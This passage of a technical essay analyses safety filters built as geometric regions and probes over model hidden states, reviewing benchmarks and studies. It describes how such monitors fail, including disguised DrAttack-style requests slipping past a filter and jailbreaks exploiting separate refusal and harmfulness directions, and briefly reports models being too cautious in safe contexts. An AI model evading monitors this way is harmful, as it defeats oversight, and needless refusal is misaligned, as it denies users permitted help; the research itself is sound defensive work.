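A fifth fact would require weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a sixth would add an 8. These are the Fibonacci numbers, and no smaller whole numbers work. $D$ needs a weight of at least 3 because of two cases in which the user isn't a clinician. A dose for an adult in an emergency is forbidden, and a reply without a dose about a minor outside an emergency is permitted. The first must score higher, so the weight of $D$ must exceed those of $M$ and $E$ combined. With ten facts, the largest weight is 55. Podolskii and Proskurin cite a theorem by Beigel that confirms the exponential growth for alternating lists like this one.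 They also show that if the boundary is curved, as a polynomial of degree $d$, the exponent shrinks by a factor of roughly $d^2$, up to a limit on $d$.

When the weights are large, small errors in the inputs can change the verdict. The best possible margin between the forbidden and permitted corners of the cube is 0.20 for three facts, 0.13 for four and 0.007 for ten. Software that estimates each fact from an embedding can guarantee the right verdict only if every estimate is within 0.125 of the true value for three facts, or 0.0035 for ten.

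A designer has a reason to use several facets even when one would do, because the rule then tolerates larger errors in the estimates. The dose rule forbids two combinations, "a dose and no clinician" and "a dose and a minor", so it can have the facets $D-C>0.5$ and $D+M>1.5$. Each estimate may then be off by almost 0.25. Splitting the ten-fact chain takes five facets and raises the tolerance from 0.0035 to 0.083.

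The designer also has to decide what the wording means. "Only clinicians may get doses, but not for minors, except in an emergency" might mean that clinicians may get doses for minors in an emergency, or that anyone may get a dose in an emergency. Each reading fits a different half-space. The verdicts differ when a member of the public asks for an adult's dose in an emergency, so the test set should include that case.

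Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018), in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*, include an earlier result that helps in choosing test cases. If we already know that the verdict comes from a half-space on $n$ facts, then $n+1$ well-chosen cases are enough to confirm a chain that uses all of them. For the dose rule, these four are enough:

- A member of the public gets a dose for an adult (forbidden).
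- A clinician gets a dose for an adult (permitted).
- A clinician gets a dose for a minor (forbidden).
- A member of the public asks about a minor and gets no dose (permitted).

The first two cases show that $C$ lowers the score, and the second and third show that $M$ raises it. The other four verdicts then follow. In a real embedding space, each wording of a case has its own vector, so a tester needs many texts for each of the four tested cases.

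### Two rules need two facets

Suppose the hospital adds a second rule, "Do not disclose a diagnosis without the patient's consent". Let $G$ stand for "discloses a diagnosis" and $S$ for "the patient has consented". A reply is forbidden if it breaks either rule. The patient is an adult in the following four cases.

| Case | $D$ | $C$ | $G$ | $S$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to the public, consent given, no diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Forbidden |
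| Diagnosis to a clinician, no consent, no dose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Forbidden |
| Dose and diagnosis to a clinician, consent given | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Permitted |
| Neither dose nor diagnosis, public, no consent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Permitted |

Each pair of vectors, forbidden and permitted, adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1), so the two pairs have the same total score for any weights. A half-space cannot separate them, because both forbidden scores would have to be above its threshold and both permitted scores at or below it, which would make the forbidden total larger.

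According to a theorem that Lozin and colleagues cite, only equal sums of this kind, sometimes with more than two cases on each side, can rule out a half-space. They also say that for a rule that mentions each fact only once, one half-space is enough exactly when the rule is a single nested chain. The simplest way to break this condition is to have two separate prohibitions, each with an exception.

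Two facets solve the problem. A reply is permitted if it satisfies both

$$2D-C+M\le 1.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad G-S\le 0.5$$

A designer who fits one half-space anyway may not notice the failure. With adult patients, $2D-2C+G-S>0.5$ correctly classifies 15 of the 16 combinations of facts. It misses the case where a reply discloses a diagnosis to a clinician without consent and states no dose. If all combinations were equally common, the filter would be 94% accurate but would let through every violation of that kind.

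The impossibility argument holds for real embeddings only if each fact shifts the vector by a fixed amount, whatever the other facts are. An encoder may not behave this way, and in thousands of dimensions a half-space will fit a few hundred texts either way. An engineer can check by taking many texts for each of the four cases and comparing the average vectors of the forbidden and permitted texts. No half-space can separate the two groups with a margin of more than half the distance between these averages.

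Some labelling systems already work as ordered lists. The one described in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) checks eight rules in a fixed order and records the first that applies. Its tests can combine several facts, such as that the response is a refusal and the request is on a harmless topic. The half-space guarantee covers only ordered lists whose tests each check a single fact. It can fail for other lists, such as the hospital's two rules, "a dose and no clinician" followed by "a diagnosis and no consent". The paper's solver check found combinations of facts that no rule covers and 96 combinations to which two rules apply. This check is worth running before drawing a region, because a region classifies every text, including those for which the policy gives no answer.

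A polytope can express any Boolean rule on a fixed list of facts, so its shape needn't be the obstacle. Whether the vector contains $C$, $M$ and $S$ at all matters more. The patient's age may appear only in an earlier message, and consent and verification are usually recorded in a database. Adding facets to the polytope can't supply facts that are missing from an embedding of the reply alone.

### How well language models apply exceptions

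Tests of language models that read the policy as text provide some evidence on how difficult exceptions are. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. For each policy, the model must list every rule that the chatbot in the conversation violated.

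At the first level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. The conversation contains enough evidence to determine whether the chatbot followed the "decisive" rules. "Distractor" rules concern the same subject, but nothing in the conversation triggers them. The second level adds exception rules, which can waive a rule the chatbot would otherwise have violated, and conditional rules, which can add requirements that make an otherwise acceptable reply a violation. The third level rewrites the policy using an invented regulatory framework, so that models can't rely on familiar categories.

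In one conversation, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot violates six rules at the first level. At the second level, exceptions waive three of the six, but the chatbot fails the replacement standards in two of those exceptions. Conditional rules add two more, for a total of seven violations.

Unlike the exception in the dose rule, these exceptions replace the old requirement with a new one. One rule forbids the chatbot from providing a database design that avoids consent checks. If the founder says that a boss is demanding the design, an exception waives this rule and requires the chatbot to provide the design with a warning that the boss's authority needs legal verification. No single half-space on the three facts "provides the design", "cites a boss" and "gives the warning" can separate violations from permitted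 cases, because the violations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) have the same sum as the permitted cases (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

The table shows how often a system found exactly the right set of violated rules.

| System | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
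| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest average score among the models that read the whole policy, using a scoring method that gives credit for near misses. All the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

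The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% exaggerates the difficulty of exceptions, because the second-level policies are also longer and a single mistake prevents an exact match. The published disagreement rates imply that GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 errors per conversation at the first level and 1.0 at the second. The average policy grew from 16 rules to 29, so the error rate per rule was just under 4% at both levels. It was roughly twice as high at the third level.

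Exceptions make up about a fifth of the rules at the second level, but they still caused more errors than any other type for most models. Judging one rule at a time raised GPT-5.5's score at this level by 16 points and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's by 40. In that setting, the researchers had already selected the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, so the models no longer had to work out which exception belonged to which rule. With regions, code that combines separate boundaries can also match each exception to its rule.

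None of these scores tests a region, because the models could compare the conversation with the policy clause by clause and reason before answering, whereas a half-space computes one weighted sum. Reasoning seems to matter most when rules interact. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, its average score rose by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third, but changed little at the first. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small guard model based on Gemma, where reasoning added seven to nine points to the F1 score on difficult combinations of input and policy but made little difference on easy ones. A fitted boundary does the same amount of computation for every text, however difficult.

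### Missed and misapplied exceptions

A system can miss an exception that applies or apply one that doesn't. With the dose rule, a missed exception blocks a clinician, and a misapplied one gives a dose to the public. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these errors, and lowering the rate of one can raise the rate of the other.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 scenarios correctly under an invented law on spacecraft certification. All seven errors were missed exceptions, and the model got those scenarios wrong every time when the researchers ran each one ten times. A prompt telling it to check each exemption separately cut missed exceptions from seven to four, but the model also misapplied 20 exceptions, and overall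 accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. The improvement is a good sign for language models, but the change is a problem for an operator who had tested the earlier behaviour. A region has an advantage here, because a stored boundary and a fixed encoder version will give the same text the same verdict next year. Simpson and colleagues propose another way to get stable verdicts, in which a language model translates the rules into formal logic and a solver applies them. Their company, Aethis, is piloting such a system. It gave the right answer in all 225 of their scenarios, but it was guaranteed to, because it runs the same formal rules that define the right answers.

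Whether models more often miss exceptions or misapply them depends on the task. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests whether models adapt their answers to professional settings, found that 3.5% of the relevant responses missed an exception and 1.3% misapplied one. For SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on exception rules and found that in 43% of them the model had applied an exception whose conditions weren't met. In one case, an exception covered users who asked exclusively about the ethics of balancing religious freedom and child welfare. GPT-5.5 applied it to a user who had also asked for detailed criteria for removing content.

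The model had matched one relevant phrase and ignored the word "exclusively". A region could easily do the same. If its boundary was trained to associate "nurse" or "clinic" with permitted replies, it would also permit a reply to a member of the public who mentions either word. A test therefore needs near misses, such as a user who claims to be a nurse but isn't verified, or an adult patient who asks about a child-resistant bottle.

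### A direct test for regions

SafePyramid, *ContextAdapt* and *Confidently Wrong* all test language models that read the rules. A direct test of regions would instead measure whether the verdict given by a boundary in a vector space changes when an exception applies. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Kazemi Rad and colleagues' system of the same name, provides a useful template. Some of its examples keep a record of an AI agent's actions fixed and change a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy. Others keep the policy fixed and change a fact in the record, such as whether the agent had authorisation. The paper's four-billion-parameter guard model reached 89.3% accuracy on the paper's own test set but 71.8% on another benchmark, where the older DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't guarantee good results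 on policies from another source.

For the dose rule, a tester could write eight texts for each drug, one for each combination of $D$, $C$ and $M$. The encoder has to receive all three facts, so each text would begin with lines stating the user's verification status and the patient's age, followed by the reply. These lines should vary in wording and position so that the boundary can't rely on one fixed phrase.

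As with minimal pairs, the tester should count a drug as correct only if all eight verdicts are right. A boundary that ignores $C$ and $M$ and flags every dose gets seven of the eight cases right but scores zero on this measure. Random guessing scores 0.4%. The tester should also report missed and misapplied exceptions separately, at the threshold the operator will use.

Fitting the region in three ways would help to locate a failure:

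- One half-space, fitted to the verdicts.
- Two facets, one for "a dose and no clinician" and one for "a dose and a minor".
- Three separate boundaries for $D$, $C$ and $M$, with the rule's logic in code.

If the separate boundaries work but the single half-space doesn't, the vectors contain the facts and the problem is how the half-space combines them. If the boundary for $C$ fails on new drugs even with plenty of training data, the encoder probably doesn't represent verification in a usable way, and adding facets won't help. The random-label control applies to all three.

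The training data must include the case in which the exception lapses. Without examples of clinicians who get doses for minors, the other seven cases fit both the full rule and a simpler one that always lets clinicians have doses. Both rules are half-spaces, so the software could learn either one from the labels, regardless of which the hospital meant. A random sample of real conversations may contain very few examples of the missing case, so the tester may have to write them.

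The tester should also repeat the comparison with longer replies. If an encoder averages its token vectors, a one-line statement of the user's status may have a large effect on the embedding of a single sentence but a much smaller one on that of a thousand-word reply. For a probe on the chatbot's hidden states, the tester can put the status line in the operator's instructions and check whether the probe still detects it at the end of a long answer.

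Finally, the tester should edit the rule. If the hospital removes the exception for clinicians, only the verdict on a clinician who gets a dose for an adult should change. A half-space fitted to the old labels won't reflect the edit until someone relabels the cases and fits it again. If each fact has its own boundary, a programmer can delete one condition in the code. A system that builds its region from the rule's text should make the change by itself, so the test should count the correct and incorrect changes in its verdicts.

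## Testing intent and context

A rule can depend on what a text says, what its writer wants, and the situation, such as who is asking, what they said before and what they will use the reply for. A message reliably contains only the first. Two people can send the same words for opposite reasons, and a chatbot can send the same reply to a patient and a doctor.

### Identical words, different verdicts

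In each row below, the reply is the same but the verdict changes.

| What differs | Reply | Forbidden when | Permitted when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day." | The user is a member of the public | The user is a verified clinician |
| What came before | "Yes, that's right." | A member of the public asked whether the usual dose is 500 mg twice a day | They asked whether metformin is a diabetes drug |
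| What the reply is for (if the rule exempts fiction) | "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day." | The user is filling a pill box | The user is writing a novel |

Identical replies have identical embeddings, so a region over the reply alone gets one situation in each row wrong. If the rule forbids message $x$ in a share $p(x)$ of the cases in which it occurs, every region is wrong in at least

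$$\min\big(p(x),\,1-p(x)\big)$$

of those cases. Suppose a chatbot sends the metformin reply 1,000 times, 100 of them to verified clinicians. Flagging the reply wrongly blocks 100 clinicians, and passing it gives 900 members of the public a dose. A region trained to make as few errors as possible will flag it. On a staff portal where 900 of the 1,000 users are clinicians, the same training would produce a region that passes it. The rule hasn't changed, but the region has, because it reflects who uses the service.

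The dose rule does not depend on intent, but a rule such as "Do not help anyone who means to poison someone" does. A carer worried about a parent's tablets and a would-be poisoner might both ask how much metformin is dangerous. A hospital can look up whether a user is a clinician, but no database records what a user wants. The conversation provides only evidence of intent, much of which a dishonest user controls. Even a very good filter can therefore only estimate intent, unless the rule's writer replaces it with something checkable, such as a verified role or a stated purpose.

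### Supplying the missing fact

There are three main ways to give a filter more than the message.

| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the whole conversation | Earlier messages and any status line the operator includes | False claims by the user enter the same vector as the operator's facts |
| Read the chatbot's hidden states | Everything the model has read so far | A boundary may not be able to read the fact, even if the model has seen it |
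| Check the fact in code | Account records and other data outside the conversation | It needs a reliable record, and intent has none |

Embedding the conversation separates the two uses of "Yes, that's right", because the questions before it differ. It works less well for the user's status. "The user is a verified clinician" in the operator's instructions and "I'm a verified clinician" in the user's message are worded similarly, but only the first should change the verdict. Hidden states avoid the problem of identical replies if the prompt contains the relevant fact, but whether a boundary can separate cases by that fact still needs testing.

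Code is the safest way to handle a fact in a database. An operator could instead give the fact to a language model that judges the text, but such judges tend to apply their own standards. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while explanations taken from other prompts made little difference. Explanations brought no consistent benefit on a multilingual set, where the judges probably knew most of the terms already. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept applying their own. A judge like this might allow text giving a metformin dose because the information seems harmless, even if the prompt includes both the rule and the user's status.

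### A direction for harmful intent

Several studies report that harmful intent can be detected from a model's hidden states. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) is the most detailed. The residual stream is the running hidden state that each layer of a transformer adds to. The study covers 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family contributes a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, modified to remove its ability to refuse.

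Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Another 50 of each served to choose the layer. To get one vector per prompt, the method takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens. It starts from the difference between the class means and adjusts the direction $w$ to increase the average of

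$$\sigma\big(w\cdot(x_i-x_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

over all pairs of a harmful prompt $i$ and a harmless prompt $j$. This is a smooth version of AUROC. A pair adds nearly 1 if the harmful prompt scores much higher, and nearly 0 if it scores much lower.

Across the 12 models, the directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The unadjusted difference between the means had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%.

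The test set also included two collections of harmful prompts that played no part in the fitting, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that look harmful. These are the mean AUROCs:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (new prompts) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The directions therefore also work on prompts from outside their training collection. Their AUROC stayed at or above 0.98 on larger Qwen3.5 models, up to nine billion parameters. All the prompts were single English messages, and none were deliberately disguised.

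Some guard models did better on the same prompts. At a 1% false positive rate, WildGuard caught 99.6% and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. ShieldGemma, with nine billion parameters, caught only 30.4% despite an AUROC of 0.939.

A direction fitted to one model doesn't always keep working after the model is trained further. In three of the families, the base model's direction worked almost as well on the instruction-trained version, with an AUROC at most 0.010 below that of the version's own direction. In Gemma-3, however, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. Fitting a new direction fixed this, so the instruction-trained model still separated the prompts, but along a different direction. An operator who updates a chatbot should therefore refit its probes, or at least retest them.

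### Two directions that both work

The direction fitted for harmful intent depends strongly on how the layer is read. For the four instruction-trained models, Llorente-Saguer put each prompt in the model's chat format and also took the hidden state at the last token, after the markers that end the user's turn. The direction fitted to these vectors was on average 73 degrees away from the one fitted to the largest values over all tokens.

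Both methods worked, with mean AUROCs of 0.991 for the last token and 0.990 for the largest values. Each method's direction still worked on the other's vectors, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.983. A probe therefore finds a direction that separates the test prompts, but the model may not use that direction.

Suppose that in a two-dimensional embedding space, harmful prompts cluster around (1, 1) and harmless ones around (0, 0). The half-spaces $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$ both separate the clusters, although their directions are perpendicular. The first classifies a new prompt at (1, 0) as harmful and the second classifies it as harmless, and we can't tell from the old test data which is right. A designer with two good probes can run both on new texts and have people review the ones on which they disagree.

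The two directions are more similar than chance would predict, although Llorente-Saguer describes them as nearly perpendicular. The angle between them is 73 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.30, while two random directions in a space of about 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03. Even so, detection from the largest values hardly depends on the last-token direction. After Llorente-Saguer removed that direction from the vectors and fitted a new one, the AUROC changed by at most 0.020.

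A related experiment removed each reading's own mean-difference direction before refitting. The mean AUROC then fell to 0.598 for the largest values and 0.780 for the last token, which Llorente-Saguer takes as evidence that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. But AUROC would drop sharply even if the signal were spread out, because removing that direction makes the class means coincide in the training data. No remaining direction can then give harmful training prompts a higher average score than harmless ones. In the toy case, both coordinates carry the signal, yet removing the direction (1, 1) moves both cluster centres to the same point.

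### Harmfulness and refusal

The last token of the prompt is a useful place to read a model's hidden states, because the model is about to start its answer there. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing one direction from the hidden states makes chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Researchers often also used this refusal direction to detect harm.

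Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness and refusal as the same thing. They looked at requests where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, such as harmful requests that the model answers. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states of these requests tended to lie near those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, they lay closer to those of harmless requests that the model answers. The earlier position seems to reflect harmfulness, and the later one what the model is about to do.

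They supported this by changing the model's hidden states. After a harmless instruction, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same shift makes the model refuse harmless instructions. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows how changing the hidden states affects the model's own judgement of harm.

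More recent work supports the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness that jailbreaks exploit and trains models to couple the two directions.

This affects both which labels to use and which token to read when building a region. If the labels come from whether a chatbot refused, the region may capture refusal rather than harmfulness and miss the harmful requests that the chatbot answers. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal instead. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

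The two directions 73 degrees apart may partly reflect the same separation, since one of them comes from the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. Llorente-Saguer's measurements can't confirm this, but they are consistent with it, because detection in the abliterated models stayed within 0.003 AUROC of the ordinary versions. However, detection would also be largely unchanged if the probe had learned the subject or style of the prompts, since removing refusal shouldn't affect either.

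### Whether the data vary intent

To show that a probe detects intent, a test has to change the intent and keep everything else as similar as possible. Comparing AdvBench with Alpaca prompts doesn't do this, because they also differ in subject, style and punctuation. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only the final punctuation gets an AUROC above 0.99, higher than the probe's. He removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but the other differences remained.

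Punctuation may explain some striking results in an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). Its detector, LatentBiopsy, was built without any harmful examples. It finds the direction along which 200 safe prompts vary most, measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's last hidden state, and flags unusual angles. In six models, it separated AdvBench from Alpaca with AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964, and AdvBench from XSTest perfectly. The harmful prompts' angles varied only about a tenth as much as the safe prompts' angles. If the harmful prompts still had their full stops, they all ended in the same token, which could produce such a tight cluster without any common intent. In the later study, which removed punctuation and also read the prompts differently, detectors fitted only to safe prompts had AUROCs below 0.78 and caught less than 5% of harmful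 prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

XSTest tests whether a probe relies on alarming words alone. Its prompts use such words with a harmless meaning, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest doesn't test whether the probe detects intent, because the harmful and harmless requests ask for different things, rather than the same thing for different reasons. Oddly, the probe separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from these harmless ones more easily than from ordinary Alpaca instructions. One possible reason is grammar, since XSTest consists mainly of questions and AdvBench of commands.

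In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out that when benign and malicious prompts are collected independently, the malicious ones may also be more technical or specific, so a difference in a model's behaviour may have nothing to do with intent. To avoid this, they designed a benchmark of 115 sets, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, matched for subject, detail and complexity, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version.

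They used the sets to test chatbots' replies. Safe replies scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and unsafe replies scored 0. On the ambiguous prompts, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.53, compared with a mean of 0.48 over 20 models. Models with similar average safety differed substantially in how often they were safe on all three versions of a task.

The same sets could test a probe, which should score the malicious version in each set higher than the benign one. Comparing prompts only within a set means the probe can't succeed just by scoring prompts about weapons higher than prompts about recipes. The test still measures only *expressed* intent, because the changed wording is the only sign of the writer's aim. It can't show whether a probe would detect a malicious user who sends the benign version.

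The reverse test keeps the intent fixed and changes how openly the text expresses it. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that both guard models and probes flag the same harmful requests less often when the wording is less explicit.

### Reflex-Guard's claim about text embeddings

Hidden states at least come from a model that has to infer what the user is asking for. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for an ordinary text encoder, saying that its embeddings "capture intent" and don't rely only on keywords. Their filter uses BGE-small, an encoder with 33 million parameters that turns each prompt into 384 numbers. A small classifier then estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the filter blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

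The best of seven classifiers caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Logistic regression, which draws a single half-space, caught 94.7%. These are good results for a filter that adds about 50 milliseconds, but the data can't show that it detects intent. Ahmed and colleagues trained on 13,000 prompts written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and 13,000 general requests from another source. A boundary that detects hostile subjects or the style of the first collection would score just as well. Their evidence for intent is that the filter rarely blocks harmless prompts, some of which concern sensitive subjects such as medicine or historical violence. They don't report separate results for the sensitive prompts, and the data contain no harmful counterparts with similar wording.

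One of their own experiments suggests the opposite. They tested 60 harmful requests in the style of DrAttack, an attack that presents a request as something harmless, such as research or education. At the default threshold, the filter caught none of them, and it assigned them an average probability of harm of 0.05. The requests were still harmful, but the framing had changed their embeddings enough for the filter to miss them.

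Ahmed and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.03 for prompts with this kind of framing, and report that it catches all 60 disguised requests without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. That result is little evidence of how often it would flag real researchers and teachers, whose prompts would contain the same phrases and so face the stricter threshold. A fair test would pair each disguised request with a genuine one with the same framing.

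The paper's figures also conflict. It says most of the 60 prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. It also says no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but a precision of 95.2% at the much higher threshold of 0.25 means about one flag in 20 was wrong. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the advice to use 0.03 has little support.

### Benchmarks that change only the context

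The cleanest test of context keeps the request word for word and changes only the situation. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 450 requests that look harmful, pairing each with one context meant to make answering safe and another meant to make it unsafe. The contexts are based on contextual integrity, a theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, including who sends and receives it. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgments.

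If the majority verdict reversed with the context for every request, a region over the request alone would score exactly 50%. Seven language models that read the context agreed with the majority on 78% to 89% of the combinations of request and context, according to results published with Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and GPT-4o worst. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models in particular often disagreed with people about safe contexts, where they tended to be too cautious.

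All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. *CIMemories*, a 2026 benchmark, tests a related skill with made-up user profiles of more than 100 personal facts each. Whether a model should reveal a fact depends on the task. For example, a user's diabetes might be essential in a letter to a doctor but improper to reveal in a letter to a landlord. The leading models tested still revealed facts improperly in up to 69% of cases.

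These benchmarks test language models, but the same design works for a region if the encoder or chatbot receives the context as well. For the dose rule, a tester could keep the metformin reply fixed and change only what comes before it:

| Context before the reply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions say that the user is a member of the public | Forbidden |
| The operator's instructions say that the user is a verified clinician | Permitted |
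| The first context, plus a line about hospital parking | Forbidden |
| The first context, plus a user message saying "I'm a verified clinician" | Forbidden |

The parking line checks that the verdict doesn't change just because the context is longer, as the irrelevant explanations do in Alloula and colleagues' experiment. A boundary that classifies the first three cases correctly but permits the fourth responds to the words "verified clinician" regardless of who wrote them. The operator should then take clinician status from the account record.

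## Testing unfamiliar data and rewording

For any rule, a learned boundary can reflect how permitted cases tend to be worded rather than what makes them permitted. For example, it might permit a reply just because the words "verified clinician" appear somewhere. An ordinary test set rarely reveals this problem because its texts come from the same sources as the training texts and are phrased similarly. Testers learn more by using texts from new sources and by rewording texts without changing the correct verdict.

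### Probes that failed on new prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful prompts on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, and they correctly labeled as harmless 79–95% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless collection they hadn't seen. But on two unseen harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, their accuracy was 0–43%.

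In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, for example, it flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so at that threshold it did worse than flagging prompts at random. A threshold set too high could explain the low detection, but not the higher rate on harmless prompts.

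Grammar may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would do almost perfectly on the familiar data, flag some of Dolly, which mixes the two, and miss nearly everything in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short phrases occur. On familiar data, these were 84–100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The familiar test was therefore too easy to distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary, though the probes may not have relied on the same words. A perfect fit to the training prompts would be even weaker evidence that a probe detects harm, because a flat boundary can often fit random labels too.

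### Harmless prompts with a harmful pattern

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four collections of prompts with harmless ones, while keeping the sentence structure and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8–37% of the harmless versions correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of two collections, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

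This is good evidence that sentence patterns influenced the probes' classifications. But the recovery after rephrasing doesn't show that the probes detected that the content was harmless, because similar probes also failed to flag most unfamiliar harmful prompts. A better control would rephrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes stopped flagging those too, they would be responding to the sentence pattern, not the content.

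Every training prompt with a harmful collection's typical phrasing was harmful, so the probes could fit the labels equally well by detecting the phrasing or the harmful content. A designer can separate the two by adding harmless prompts with the same phrasing to the training set.

The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words like "kill", but sentence patterns may have contributed here too, since most of the prompts are questions. Testing the same questions with neutral verbs would distinguish between these explanations.

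Changing the layer helped only a little. In three of the models, the probes' accuracy on AdvBench was 23–33% at the first layer, 32–46% at the middle and 34–43% at the last. But when Wang and colleagues asked the same three models whether each prompt was safe, they classified 96.5–99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, along with nearly all the harmless prompts. The models can therefore recognise these requests as harmful. It's less clear whether the hidden states given to the probes contained a usable signal, because asking the question changes the hidden states that follow it.

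### Leaving out one source at a time

One harmful collection gives a probe very little to learn from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a much broader mixture of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent processes. For each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out.

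Ordinary cross-validation instead shuffles all the prompts together, so the probe is always trained on other prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The table compares the two tests by AUROC.

| Model | Familiar sources | Left-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

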